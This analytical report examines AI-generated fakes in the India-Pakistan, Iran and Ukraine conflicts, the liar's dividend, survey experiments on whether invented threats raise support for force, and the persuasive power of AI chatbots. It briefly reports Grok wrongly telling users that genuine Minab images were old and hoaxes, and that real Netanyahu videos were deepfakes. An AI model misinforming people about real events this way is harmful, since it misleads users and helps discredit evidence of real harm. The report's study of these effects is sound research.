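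The story that India had destroyed Karachi port spread widely without AI. On 8 May a Hindu nationalist account posted that the whole port was "in ashes", and the post got two million views in four days. ISD found at least ten Indian news channels that relied on such posts to report an attack. An Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared a post that presented a picture of a 2023 naval drill as the attack. On 9 May the port's own account announced heavy damage, but the port blames a hacker for that post. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes an anchor clapping as he told viewers that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, then saying it would be fun if the navy set fire to the port.

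The false claims that inflated a threat mostly used no AI. CSOH lists four Indian outlets that reported a suicide bombing by "terrorists from Pakistan" in the Rajouri district, which the authorities never confirmed. Others described a local teacher killed by Pakistani shelling in Poonch as a Pakistani terrorist.

Pakistan's state news agency claimed that India had fired six ballistic missiles and that five had landed in Amritsar, an Indian city sacred to Sikhs. According to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), the real Chaudhry repeated on national television that Indian missiles had hit Indian territory. Indian officials and fact-checkers rejected the claim.

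Much of the AI content that the Digital Rights Foundation found was meant to humiliate. Pakistani accounts spread a false rumour that their forces had captured a female Indian pilot, and illustrated it with AI videos of Indian servicewomen, many of them sexualised. Fakes also kept appearing after the fighting ended. BOOM, the Indian fact-checking site that consulted Farid, later reported that it had debunked more than 30 pieces of synthetic media since the conflict began, and traced a group of the accounts behind them to Pakistan.

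### The wars with Iran

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Israeli government paid for advertisements with AI-generated scenes of Europe turning into a wasteland because of Iran, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's review of earlier research. Viewers presumably knew the scenes were imaginary, but the advertisements still presented Iran as a danger to the whole continent. They are the clearest example of AI-made threat inflation in these conflicts, though how people responded to them is unknown.

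Alimardani and Rigot (2026) write in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that, during the same war, AI-generated alerts and forged official messages circulated among Iranians alongside real Israeli warnings to evacuate. Some of the real warnings were vague or came in the middle of the night, and people could not tell whether a message was a trick or meant that bombs were coming. The false alerts could make an attack seem nearer than it was, but they mainly affected whether people fled, not whether they supported a war.

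AI fakes became much more common after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The New York Times found more than 110 different AI images and videos about the war in two weeks (Thompson 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). Brookings counted more than 5,000 user-written notes on X that mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes had made up about 7 to 8 per cent of all notes for two months, compared with 1.5 per cent around the 2024 US election.

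The 5,000 figure is a count of notes, not fakes. Several notes can concern the same video, and a note's author can mistake a real video for an AI-generated one. The search terms also included "bot", so the count would include any note that accused an account of being automated.

Much of the AI material showed Iran winning, with American warships on fire, Tel Aviv exploding and US soldiers in tears. Iran released some of this imagery through state-affiliated channels, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2026). Iranian officials made similar claims without AI. In *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh note that the head of Iran's security council claimed, without evidence, that more than 500 American soldiers had died in a few days. They also found fakes with the opposite message, in which Revolutionary Guards fled with their families.

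In Ward's *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University in Qatar, suggests that images exaggerating Iran's strength may have been meant to worry the Gulf states enough that they would press for de-escalation. If so, somebody was inflating a threat to stop a war, although such images could also frighten Iran's enemies into hitting harder.

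Governments also published openly edited material. Jones describes American videos that mixed war footage with Hollywood clips and favoured "humiliation" over empathy, and Iranian memes that mocked the United States in return. Such videos can make a war look like entertainment, even though they don't trick anyone about what happened. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who doesn't speak Persian, posted a 72-second video in which he urged Iranians in Persian to take to the streets and "finish the job" of overthrowing their rulers. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the video combined real pictures with an AI-generated voice.

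Most of the atrocity images were about real events. Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated the strike on the Minab school with an AI image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. A British MP shared an AI picture of parents at the children's funeral. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the earliest account to post the picture had called it a "symbolic" AI image. An expert noticed that several of the burial shrouds had the same face on them.

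One AI image did support an argument for war. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted a picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the Iranian government's massacre of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot believe the aim was to show that the government's brutality justified the war. The massacre was real, and the war was already in its second month, too late for the picture to have helped start it. The picture would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence of the death toll.

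AI fakes are harder to separate from older methods when one video contains both. In October 2026 a compilation of supposed American strikes on Iran turned out to include old clips from Lebanon and Gaza as well as fake material, according to Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran' includes fake and old footage* (2026). Anyone checking such a compilation has to verify each clip separately, because one genuine clip is not evidence that the others are genuine.

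### Towns that Russia had not captured

Russia's AI videos of 2026 portray it as winning the war. Bern's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian sources using AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim Ukrainian territory that Russia had not seized. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington, where Bern works, had identified 35 such videos by November, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

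In one fake video, a soldier waves a Russian flag from a ruined building in the town of Dobropillya. Partway through, the flag jumps and is then attached to the pole by its other edge. Russia's defence ministry circulated the clip, and President Vladimir Putin announced that the town had fallen. Nearly three weeks later, Ukrainian troops still held it. In another video, from July, an oversized soldier stands outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz and then vanishes. A week later the ministry claimed to have captured the village, but Ukraine's general staff said Russian troops were 10 kilometres away at the time.

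The institute's analyst thinks individual units made the videos on their own initiative. Commanders are under heavy pressure to report advances, and people familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that false reports travel up the chain of command and headquarters then plans its next attack from positions that Russian troops don't hold. An army that deceives itself this way underestimates its enemy, which could encourage escalation as easily as fear could. But these sources were describing false reports as a whole, and none said that a general had relied on an AI video.

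Real footage can serve the same purpose. Ukraine's National Guard says that Russian soldiers sometimes creep into the outskirts of a village in pairs just to film themselves with a flag. Such a video is genuine, but it doesn't show that Russia has captured the village.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018, when deepfakes were still rare.

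Some of the doubt is reasonable. A viewer who knows nothing else about a war photograph should be 99 per cent sure it is real if one in 100 is fake, but only 70 per cent sure if 30 in 100 are. The more fakes other people have made, the easier it is to discredit a genuine photograph just by labelling it "AI".

After the strike on Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Iranian opposition supporters abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic. Iran's government had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, which probably made the accusation easier to believe.

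Other people dismissed genuine Minab footage without mentioning AI. DW, the German broadcaster, debunked a claim that a video of the destroyed school showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When users tried to check a real picture of the damage with Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, its replies for hours wrongly described the picture as old and the news reports as a hoax.

Zhang (2026), in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, reports that in July 2026 President Trump also dismissed the evidence of American responsibility as "AI", even though internal Pentagon investigations had pointed to the United States. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) had a milder headline, in which Trump only allowed that AI could have made the footage. Trump also made a broader defence that didn't depend on AI. DeCamp (2026), in *Trump Still Won’t Admit the US Is Responsible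 for the Minab School Massacre*, quotes him telling Fox News that missiles were flying everywhere and "I don't know how anybody could say that we shot it".

These denials matter to a debate about force because they hide the harm a war does. A voter who thinks the graves are fake will think the bombing is more precise than it is.

People can also make fakes to discredit real evidence. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from a Gaza hospital. Other accounts then shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An investigator found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

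People on every side falsely call real footage fake. In March 2026 some users decided that a real video of Netanyahu was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers, and took it as a sign that he was dead. Grok also called videos of him deepfakes. He released several more videos to show that he was alive, but the rumours continued. A year earlier, critics of an Israeli-backed aid group had called its video of cheering Palestinians AI-generated, but Farid found no sign of AI in it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but misleading, because it suggested that hungry people queuing for food supported the group handing it out.

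People often call genuine footage fake, but this evidence doesn't show how many others believe them. Nobody appears to have measured how much the accusations about Minab changed what Americans or Iranians thought had happened there.

### What view counts leave out

X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, and can count the same person several times. The 9.6 million views of the Rawalpindi stadium image might represent 4.8 million people who each saw it twice. Even if all of them were Indian, they would be about 0.3 per cent of India's population. Some would have scrolled past the image, and others would have recognised it as fake.

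Likes are a little more informative than views, but people also like things they find funny or patriotic. The stadium image received 1.3 likes per 100 views, the claim that Karachi port was in ashes received 3, and the most popular copy of the Chaudhry deepfake received 0.16. These figures don't show that the deepfake convinced fewer people, because the accounts that shared the three posts had different followers.

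Totals can mislead even more. The Digital Rights Foundation lists 17 YouTube channels that posted false or hateful content about the conflict. Together they have 48.9 million views, but one business coach's channel accounts for 48.5 million. Cyabra's *How Iran used AI to fight a war online* credits a pro-Iranian campaign with more than 105 million views on TikTok alone. Cyabra sells detection of fake accounts, so it benefits from large numbers. Even an accurate count would not show where the viewers lived, what they believed before, or whether the videos made them want more war or less.

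### Whether AI content has led a government to use force

No documented case from these wars shows AI content leading a government to use force. The order of events rules it out as the main cause of the largest decisions. India struck Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 people, and the Chaudhry deepfake appeared a day after the strike. The flood of AI videos about Iran followed the first American and Israeli strikes. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for more than four years when its units began to fake the capture of towns.

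AI content could still have influenced later decisions within each war. CSOH's researchers write that false posts in May 2025 "fed into real-world escalation", but they don't test this claim. The Digital Rights Foundation's researchers say they did not measure effects on public opinion. Secrecy also limits what anyone can know so soon, as it did for decades after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

A fake can at least provoke a threat, as an older hoax shows. In December 2016 a website published an invented story, using only text, in which an Israeli defence minister who had already left office threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and nothing further happened.

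In 2026, when the United States was already at war, AI videos seemed to show the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* burning at sea. Trump said he called his generals to ask whether the videos were real. He then announced that Iran had not even shot at the ship. He could settle the matter with a phone call because the carrier belonged to his own navy. He would have had no American crew to ask about a video of an enemy moving missiles towards a border.

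## Testing whether false claims and images raise support for force

Survey experiments can show how a fake affects opinion, which view counts can't. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested four ways of presenting foreign policy material: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone and a short text. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that the video would stir the strongest emotions and shift policy preferences the most. But its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness, so detail seems to matter more than video.

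Comparing formats doesn't show how much an invented crisis changes opinion. This comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of AI, because it didn't include a version of the video made without it. Debates about AI and war often merge three questions: whether the content of a threat matters, whether video adds to text, and whether AI adds to what human forgers can already do. Suppose an AI video of a missile launch raised support for air strikes by 20 points. If a typed paragraph making the same claim would have raised it just as much, neither the video format nor the use of AI increased support further.

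### Whether the content of a threat matters

The closest test took place in Russia a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (Krishnarajan and Tolstrup, 2023) reports a survey of 4,144 Russians in February and March 2021. Participants read about an invented event in Latvia or Georgia, two small neighbours of Russia. The comparison group read that the neighbour had redesigned its passport to look less like the Russian one. Others read either that it was funding long-range missiles near the border and had called Russians weak, or that it had stopped Russian children learning Russian in primary school and had called Russians uncultured. Some also read a reaction from President Vladimir Putin. Everyone then said whether they favoured using military force against the neighbour.

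| Story | Favour force, no statement from Putin | Favour force, Putin calls it a "direct threat" |
|---|---|---|
| New passport (comparison group) | 8% | not tested |
| Limits on learning Russian | 13% | 22% |
| Missiles near the border | 40% | 48% |

The missile story alone added 32 points. By the researchers' count, most earlier experiments on public support for war had found effects of 7 to 14 points.

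A government can inflate a threat by inventing an event or by exaggerating what a real one means, and these figures allow a rough comparison of the two. The invented missiles added 32 points, and Putin's alarm about them added another 8, with a plausible range of 1 to 15. Across both stories, his alarm affected his supporters much more than his opponents.

When Putin said that he was not greatly concerned, support for force stayed at about the level the story had produced, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall. They suggest that some people may have taken the remark as contempt for a weak enemy, or that calming the public takes more than one sentence. If this also happens outside Russia, a leader who spreads a false alarm may struggle to reverse its effect.

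Several features of the experiment probably made the effect larger. The missile story came with an insult, so it's unclear how much of the 32-point effect was due to the missiles. Respondents also saw no arguments against force. They were as willing to attack Latvia as Georgia, even though only Latvia belongs to NATO, which someone would probably have pointed out in a real debate.

In *The Evil Enemy*, the social psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen tested whether conspiracy theories about foreign governments have a similar effect. In one experiment, 600 Americans read either a conspiratorial account of Ukraine or a neutral history. Those who read the conspiracy theory were more supportive of Russia's invasion. In another, 803 Americans read about a war between two imaginary countries, so nobody could have held an opinion about them beforehand. Dolan (2025), in *Conspiracy theories can significantly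 influence public support for war*, reports that people who read about a plot involving chemical weapons were more willing to support the war and less willing to send humanitarian aid.

Van Prooijen and his colleagues also surveyed people in Greece and Slovakia twice, two months apart. Those who believed conspiracy theories about Ukraine and its allies at the start became more supportive of the invasion. Less consistently, people who already supported the invasion became more likely to believe the theories. A third pair of surveys, in four countries after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, found much the same pattern with theories about the Israeli government. Like the polls on Iraq, these surveys can't show how much of the support the beliefs caused. The two experiments can at least show that the story influences support.

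In most of this work, people judged a war their own country was not fighting. An American persuaded that Ukraine is dangerous may approve of Russia's invasion without wanting American troops to fight. That belief may even make the United States less involved. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports two survey experiments, one on the day of the invasion and one in February 2024, that randomly exposed people to false Russian justifications for the war. Some of the claims reduced support for sanctions on Russia and for military aid to Ukraine, and the most emotional claims were especially likely to do so. The same inflated threat can therefore help an attacker start a war and discourage other countries from joining it.

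### Attack presented as defence

Leaders who start wars often say that they are defending themselves. Snijder, Gross and De Dreu (2025), in *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, analysed 261 public declarations of war from a database covering 1508 to 1941. They agreed on who the attacker was in 237 cases. Attackers claimed self-defence in 64 per cent of their declarations and defenders in 81 per cent. The researchers counted whoever used force first as the attacker, so some attackers who claimed self-defence may have sincerely expected an attack.

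The researchers tested whether people can tell attackers from defenders by showing 252 British residents short excerpts from leaders' speeches, with all names, dates and places removed. Half the excerpts came from attackers, and participants earned 30 pence for each excerpt they classified correctly. They recognised 69 per cent of the defenders but only 46 per cent of the attackers, slightly worse than guessing. Their support for a leader, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 1.9 points higher when they thought the leader was defending. Whether the leader really was defending had no measurable effect on their support.

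The 1.9 points may overstate the label's effect, because readers were not randomly assigned to believe that a speech was defensive. Readers who liked a speech for other reasons may have been more inclined to call it defensive.

The researchers also gave the excerpts to two versions of ChatGPT, in 2,162 queries. GPT-4 did worse than the human readers, recognising only 22 per cent of the attackers. Developers have since replaced both models, but an analyst could run the same test on a current one. A model that mistakes an attacker for a defender understates a threat if the attacker is foreign, but helps to inflate one if the attacker is the user's own government.

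A separate laboratory experiment measured how much people would spend on a contest. Its 312 participants competed in teams of one leader and two followers. Each follower received 20 points per round and chose how many to spend. If the attacking team's followers outspent the defenders, they took the defenders' remaining points. Only the leaders knew which team was attacking. In one version of the game they had to tell their followers the truth, and in the other they could lie.

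Attacking leaders who could lie did so in 39 per cent of rounds, and their followers then spent about 3.6 points more. Spending rose over time when lying was possible and fell when it was not. Attacking leaders earned more when lying was possible, while everyone else earned less.

The instructions never mentioned war, enemies or defence, and called the two sides Role A and Role Z. The followers heard no patriotic speech, so they may have just calculated that a defender has more to lose. They also could not check what their leader told them, which the researchers compare to living in a dictatorship or to the first days of a crisis.

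### News of a real war

True reports can raise support for force too. In *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024) surveyed 4,008 people in China in June 2022 and 3,193 more a year later. Some read about Russia's invasion, and the comparison group read about festivals. In 2022, reading about the invasion raised support for using force in general by 0.17 points and support for using it against Taiwan by 0.21, both on a five-point scale, according to the article's appendix. In 2023, the effect on support for force against Taiwan was 0.18, and the general effect had shrunk to 0.08, which could be due to chance. The threat stories in the Russian experiment raised support by about 0.4 points, also on a five-point scale.

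Other participants in the Chinese study also read that Western countries were giving Ukraine military help. In 2022 their support for force was no higher than the comparison group's, so the added fact cancelled the effect. The 2023 results were less clear. The study concerned a foreign war, not a danger to China, but it is one of the few to test what happens when people also hear about the likely drawbacks of using force.

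### Anger or fear

Many people assume that threat claims work by frightening people. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tested this with professionally produced television news reports about an attack on a railway. They surveyed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel in October 2018. In some reports, seven passengers died when a train derailed. In others, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each attack was either a cyberattack or a conventional one, and the comparison group saw no video. All the averages below are on a scale from 1 to 6:

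| What people saw | Support for strikes | Anger | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack, seven dead | 3.42 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| Cyberattack, seven dead | 3.26 | 2.21 | 3.29 |
| Conventional attack, money stolen | 3.23 | 2.17 | 3.11 |
| Cyberattack, money stolen | 3.02 | 1.82 | 2.96 |
| No video | 3.33 | 1.36 | 2.35 |

The videos made people much angrier and more anxious, but they didn't raise support for strikes above the level in the group that saw none. That group also had to say how it would respond to an attack, and a follow-up survey of 737 people suggested that its members had imagined one with many deaths. The experiment therefore has no neutral baseline for measuring a rise. The deadly attacks did produce about 0.2 points more support than the thefts.

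Shandler and colleagues conclude that anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of personal threat, links seeing an attack to wanting retaliation. In their statistical model, anger adds about 0.1 points to support for strikes. But they randomly assigned only the videos, and people who already favour retaliation may get angry more easily.

This seems to conflict with van Prooijen's finding that conspiracy theories raise support for war partly by making the other side look threatening, but the two studies measured different things. Shandler and colleagues asked whether an attack threatened people's own safety, finances and values, while van Prooijen asked how threatening the supposed conspirators were. A person can think an enemy is dangerous without being personally afraid. If anger matters most, an invented atrocity should raise support for force more than an invented missile programme, but none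 of these experiments compared the two.

### Whether video adds to text

*Let's Get Reel*, the most direct evidence on this question, found no advantage for video over a long text. Most other comparisons measured whether people believed a fake or what they thought of a politician. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested false claims about the invasion of Ukraine and about MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, on 982 Americans. The claims came as text, AI-generated still images or miscaptioned real videos. People found the miscaptioned video more credible and engaging than text for Ukraine but not for the airliner, and the AI images rarely did better than text or video.

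Video does seem to make false claims more effective when the target is a person. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos implicating politicians in sex, corruption or prejudice scandals badly damaged their reputations, while text-only fakes did not. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in which repeated deepfakes lowered opinions of politicians even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Viewers' wider political beliefs did not shift.

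A possible explanation is that a clip of someone saying something disgraceful is enough to make viewers dislike them, while people need reasons to support a war, and text can give those as well as video can. If so, a deepfake of an enemy leader boasting about a massacre might raise support for force more than a fake video of an explosion would, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Experiments also remove what may be video's biggest advantage, its reach. Most participants assigned the long text presumably read it because they had agreed to take part. On a phone, few people would finish several paragraphs about a border dispute, but a video starts playing by itself. Video could therefore change more minds than text even if it persuades each person no better.

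### Whether AI adds to human fabrication

Propaganda can persuade many people without AI. *Justifying an Invasion* reports a survey of 19 countries in April and May 2022 about two false Russian claims, that neo-Nazis controlled Ukraine's government and that the United States was funding biological weapons research there. In every country at least 14 per cent of people believed one or both claims, and in 11 countries more than a quarter did. The survey measured belief rather than support for the invasion, but it gives a rough baseline for judging how much AI adds.

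To isolate AI's contribution, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only how it is produced. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler did this in *Beyond Credibility*, a study of 802 people. The same politician conveyed the same false message in a deepfake, a crude edit and a real video with a false context. Viewers did not find such fakes very credible. The researchers also measured what false beliefs people formed and what they thought of the politician. They did not ask about military force, but other researchers could easily reuse the design with a general or a foreign president.

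A study of that size might find "no significant difference" between a deepfake and a crude human-made edit even if the real difference were large enough to matter in a divided country. With 802 people split evenly into three groups, and about 40 per cent of them in favour of air strikes, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Detecting a 3-point difference would require about 4,200 people per group, though 25 per group would be enough for an effect as large as the one in Russia.

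Matching the messages also leaves out the effects of AI's speed and low cost. A forger who needed a week to make one convincing video may now produce 50 in a day and keep using the ones that spread. AI can also hold a conversation, which a fixed video cannot. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that language models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

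### How far the results apply outside the survey

Most of these experiments showed people a single message and asked for their opinion a few minutes later. Repetition might strengthen the effect, and time might weaken it. The effects were probably larger than they would be in a country with a free press, because participants saw no rival messages. That difference would probably be smaller in a country like Russia, where most people rarely hear the other side. Participants also faced no consequences for their answers, and it is easier to favour force against Latvia in an online survey than after hearing how many soldiers would die.

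A false claim may change what people believe without changing what they want. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports that fact-checks of pro-Russian claims reduced false beliefs among people in five countries but did not change their views on which side to support. Hostility can also lead people to believe false claims. *Information battleground*, a study of Ukrainians conducted mainly in December 2020, found that people who saw their country as in conflict with Russia were more inclined to believe and share false news about Russia. An editor who reads that "people who believed the fake were more hawkish" should ask whether researchers randomly assigned who saw the fake.

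Researchers also can't ethically frighten people about a war without telling them the truth afterwards. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup explained at the end of their survey that the events were invented and that relations with Latvia and Georgia had not worsened. Shandler and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would see an authentic news story, and admitted afterwards that it was scripted. Their ethics board required them to exclude anyone with symptoms of post-traumatic stress or a trauma in the previous two years. This protected people but also removed some who might have reacted most strongly. Once researchers correct a false story, they can no longer measure how long people would have kept believing it.

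### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments compared an exaggerated threat with an accurate account of the same threat. In the Russian experiment, the comparison group read about a passport, so the experiment compared a threat with no threat. A true report of new missiles might have raised support for force just as much. To measure the effect of exaggeration, researchers need a case in which the evidence supports some concern, such as a neighbour that experts think is three to eight years away from having a rocket that can reach the capital.

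Five groups would be enough to separate the three questions:

| Group | What people receive | Compared with the group above, it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A text on an unrelated subject | |
| 2 | A text saying the rocket is three to eight years away | The effect of an accurate warning |
| 3 | A text saying the rocket will be ready by the spring | The effect of inflation |
| 4 | A video with the same claim, made by people without AI | The effect of video |
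| 5 | A video with the same script, made with AI | The effect of AI |

Half of each group should also see a reply from an opposition politician or an independent expert. The researchers should then ask all participants whether they believe the claim, how angry and afraid they are, and whether they support a particular action, such as air strikes expected to kill a stated number of people. They should ask the same questions again a month later.

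Detecting differences of 3 points would take about 21,000 people. Van Prooijen's Slovak survey lost almost a quarter of its participants in two months, so a team might recruit 27,000 to allow for similar losses. Two more groups could test the effect of volume. Two teams with the same budget, one using AI and one not, would each produce a week of posts for a simulated social media feed. This would reflect how AI changes propaganda more closely than comparing two videos with the same script.

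The hardest choice is whether to use real countries. A realistic fake about a real neighbour could leak and start the panic the researchers wanted to study, and withholding the truth for a month would be hard to defend. Using imaginary countries avoids both problems. Earlier research cited by Krishnarajan and Tolstrup suggests that people are more willing to support war against imaginary countries, so the overall level of support would mean little. The differences between groups would still be informative, because everyone who received a warning would be judging the same imaginary neighbour.

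## Estimating how far AI messages could move opinion on war

A survey experiment shows how far a message moves the people who receive it. In a real country most people never receive the message, some who do soon forget it, and others hear the opposite argument the next day. An assessor can allow for this with a short formula:

Change in average opinion = (share of people reached × average effect on them × share of the effect that lasts) − effect of opposing messages

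In a hypothetical case, supporters of air strikes set up a chatbot to argue for them. It talks to 5 per cent of adults and moves them 10 points towards strikes on a scale from 0 to 100. If 40 per cent of that effect remains when the government decides, average opinion has moved by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.2 points. A short video that reaches half of all adults and moves them by a lasting 1 point would shift average opinion by 0.5 points, even though its effect on each person is a tenth of the chatbot's initial effect. If opponents of the strikes then run a campaign that moves average opinion back by 0.3 points, the net shift from the video is 0.2 points.

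The formula is rough. It leaves out people who hear the argument second-hand, and it assumes that opposing messages cancel out, when someone who hears both may end up trusting neither. The effect used in the formula also has to be an average over everyone reached, including people who already agreed, but many studies report only the effect on opponents, which is usually larger.

Units are a bigger source of error than the arithmetic. An assessor who confuses a change in average opinion with a change in the share of supporters could nearly double an estimate without noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved their average opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point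 scale, or about 12 per cent of the distance from one end to the other. It also raised support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, because a small change of mind can move someone from "neutral" to "support".

### How far one message moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a 200-word text by a model instead of talking to it.

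Also in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published a *Nature* study of chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part in 2025 (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The American conversations lasted roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

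The table sets these results beside those of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans. All the effects are in points out of 100, measured straight after the message:

| What people received | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 200-word text by GPT-4o | 6.1 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 9.0 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Conversation with an ordinary member of the public | 4.7 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
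| Conversation with a professional canvasser | 6.9 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Conversation with a leading AI model | about 13 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters | 3.9 | Lin and colleagues |
| Pro-Trump chatbot, likely Harris voters | 1.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Chatbot for the other side, Canada and Poland | about 10 | Lin and colleagues |

The text by GPT-4o had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. A text would therefore have the same total effect as the conversation if it reached about one and a half times as many people. That is easy because people can read a post without agreeing to a conversation.

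In the American election, opposing messages would have partly offset each other. If each chatbot had talked to the same number of voters from the other side, the average shift across the two groups would have been (3.9 − 1.5) ÷ 2, or 1.2 points towards Harris, before any of it faded. The effects were much smaller than in Canada and Poland, perhaps because Americans already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

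Most actors can't afford the largest models, but they may not need them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training. The researchers built a program that predicted which of several possible replies would persuade a person most. Using it to choose replies made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government or armed group could do the same without any safeguards a large developer might impose.

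### How quickly the effect fades

Four experiments measured opinions again after a delay:

| What people discussed with a chatbot | Delay | Share of the effect left | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of social media | 3 weeks | 60% | Velez and colleagues |
| British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| College benefits for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
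| British political issues | 5–10 months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

The 40 per cent in the invented example is therefore reasonable for a decision about a month away. After ten months, the chatbot's 0.2 points would have shrunk to about 0.07. The effect of human persuasion faded at least as much, proportionally. In the last of these experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

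The right figure depends on how soon the government will decide. The public campaign for invading Iraq lasted about seven months, long enough for most of the effect of a single conversation to fade unless someone repeated the message. If a parliament votes on air strikes within a week, most of the effect may remain.

### The cost of getting people to listen

The share of people reached is the hardest number to find, because most researchers pay people to take part. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate it in their 2025 study of chatbots and campaign videos. In an experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher moved opinion by almost the same amount, immediately and five weeks later. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds moved opinion as much as the chatbot or slightly more, so AI had no advantage over video in either experiment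 once people were paying attention.

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. When they offered a dollar for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on those who chatted, so opinion among everyone who saw the advertisement would move by about 0.04 points.

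They estimated that persuading one voter would cost less with a chatbot ($48 to $74) than with a video ($100). They still concluded that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, because so few people would accept the invitation and because the paid survey site they also used had only about 110,000 active American users.

However, the $100 figure depends on a pessimistic assumption about the video. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. They used the lowest for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The study is good evidence that few people will click on a political chatbot, but it doesn't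 establish which method is cheaper.

Newer models have since been more persuasive than the videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which conversations with four models raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the video figure is an adjusted result from the earlier study. These are large gains, but they apply only to people who have the conversation. On the immigration figures, a video would change overall support as much if it reached about 50% more people than the conversations did.

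AI removes the limit that staffing used to place on a campaign's reach. To have 14-minute conversations with 5 per cent of a country of 50 million adults in ten days, a campaign would need about 7,300 people talking for eight hours a day without a break. A chatbot could handle all of those conversations, but 2.5 million adults would still have to want to talk.

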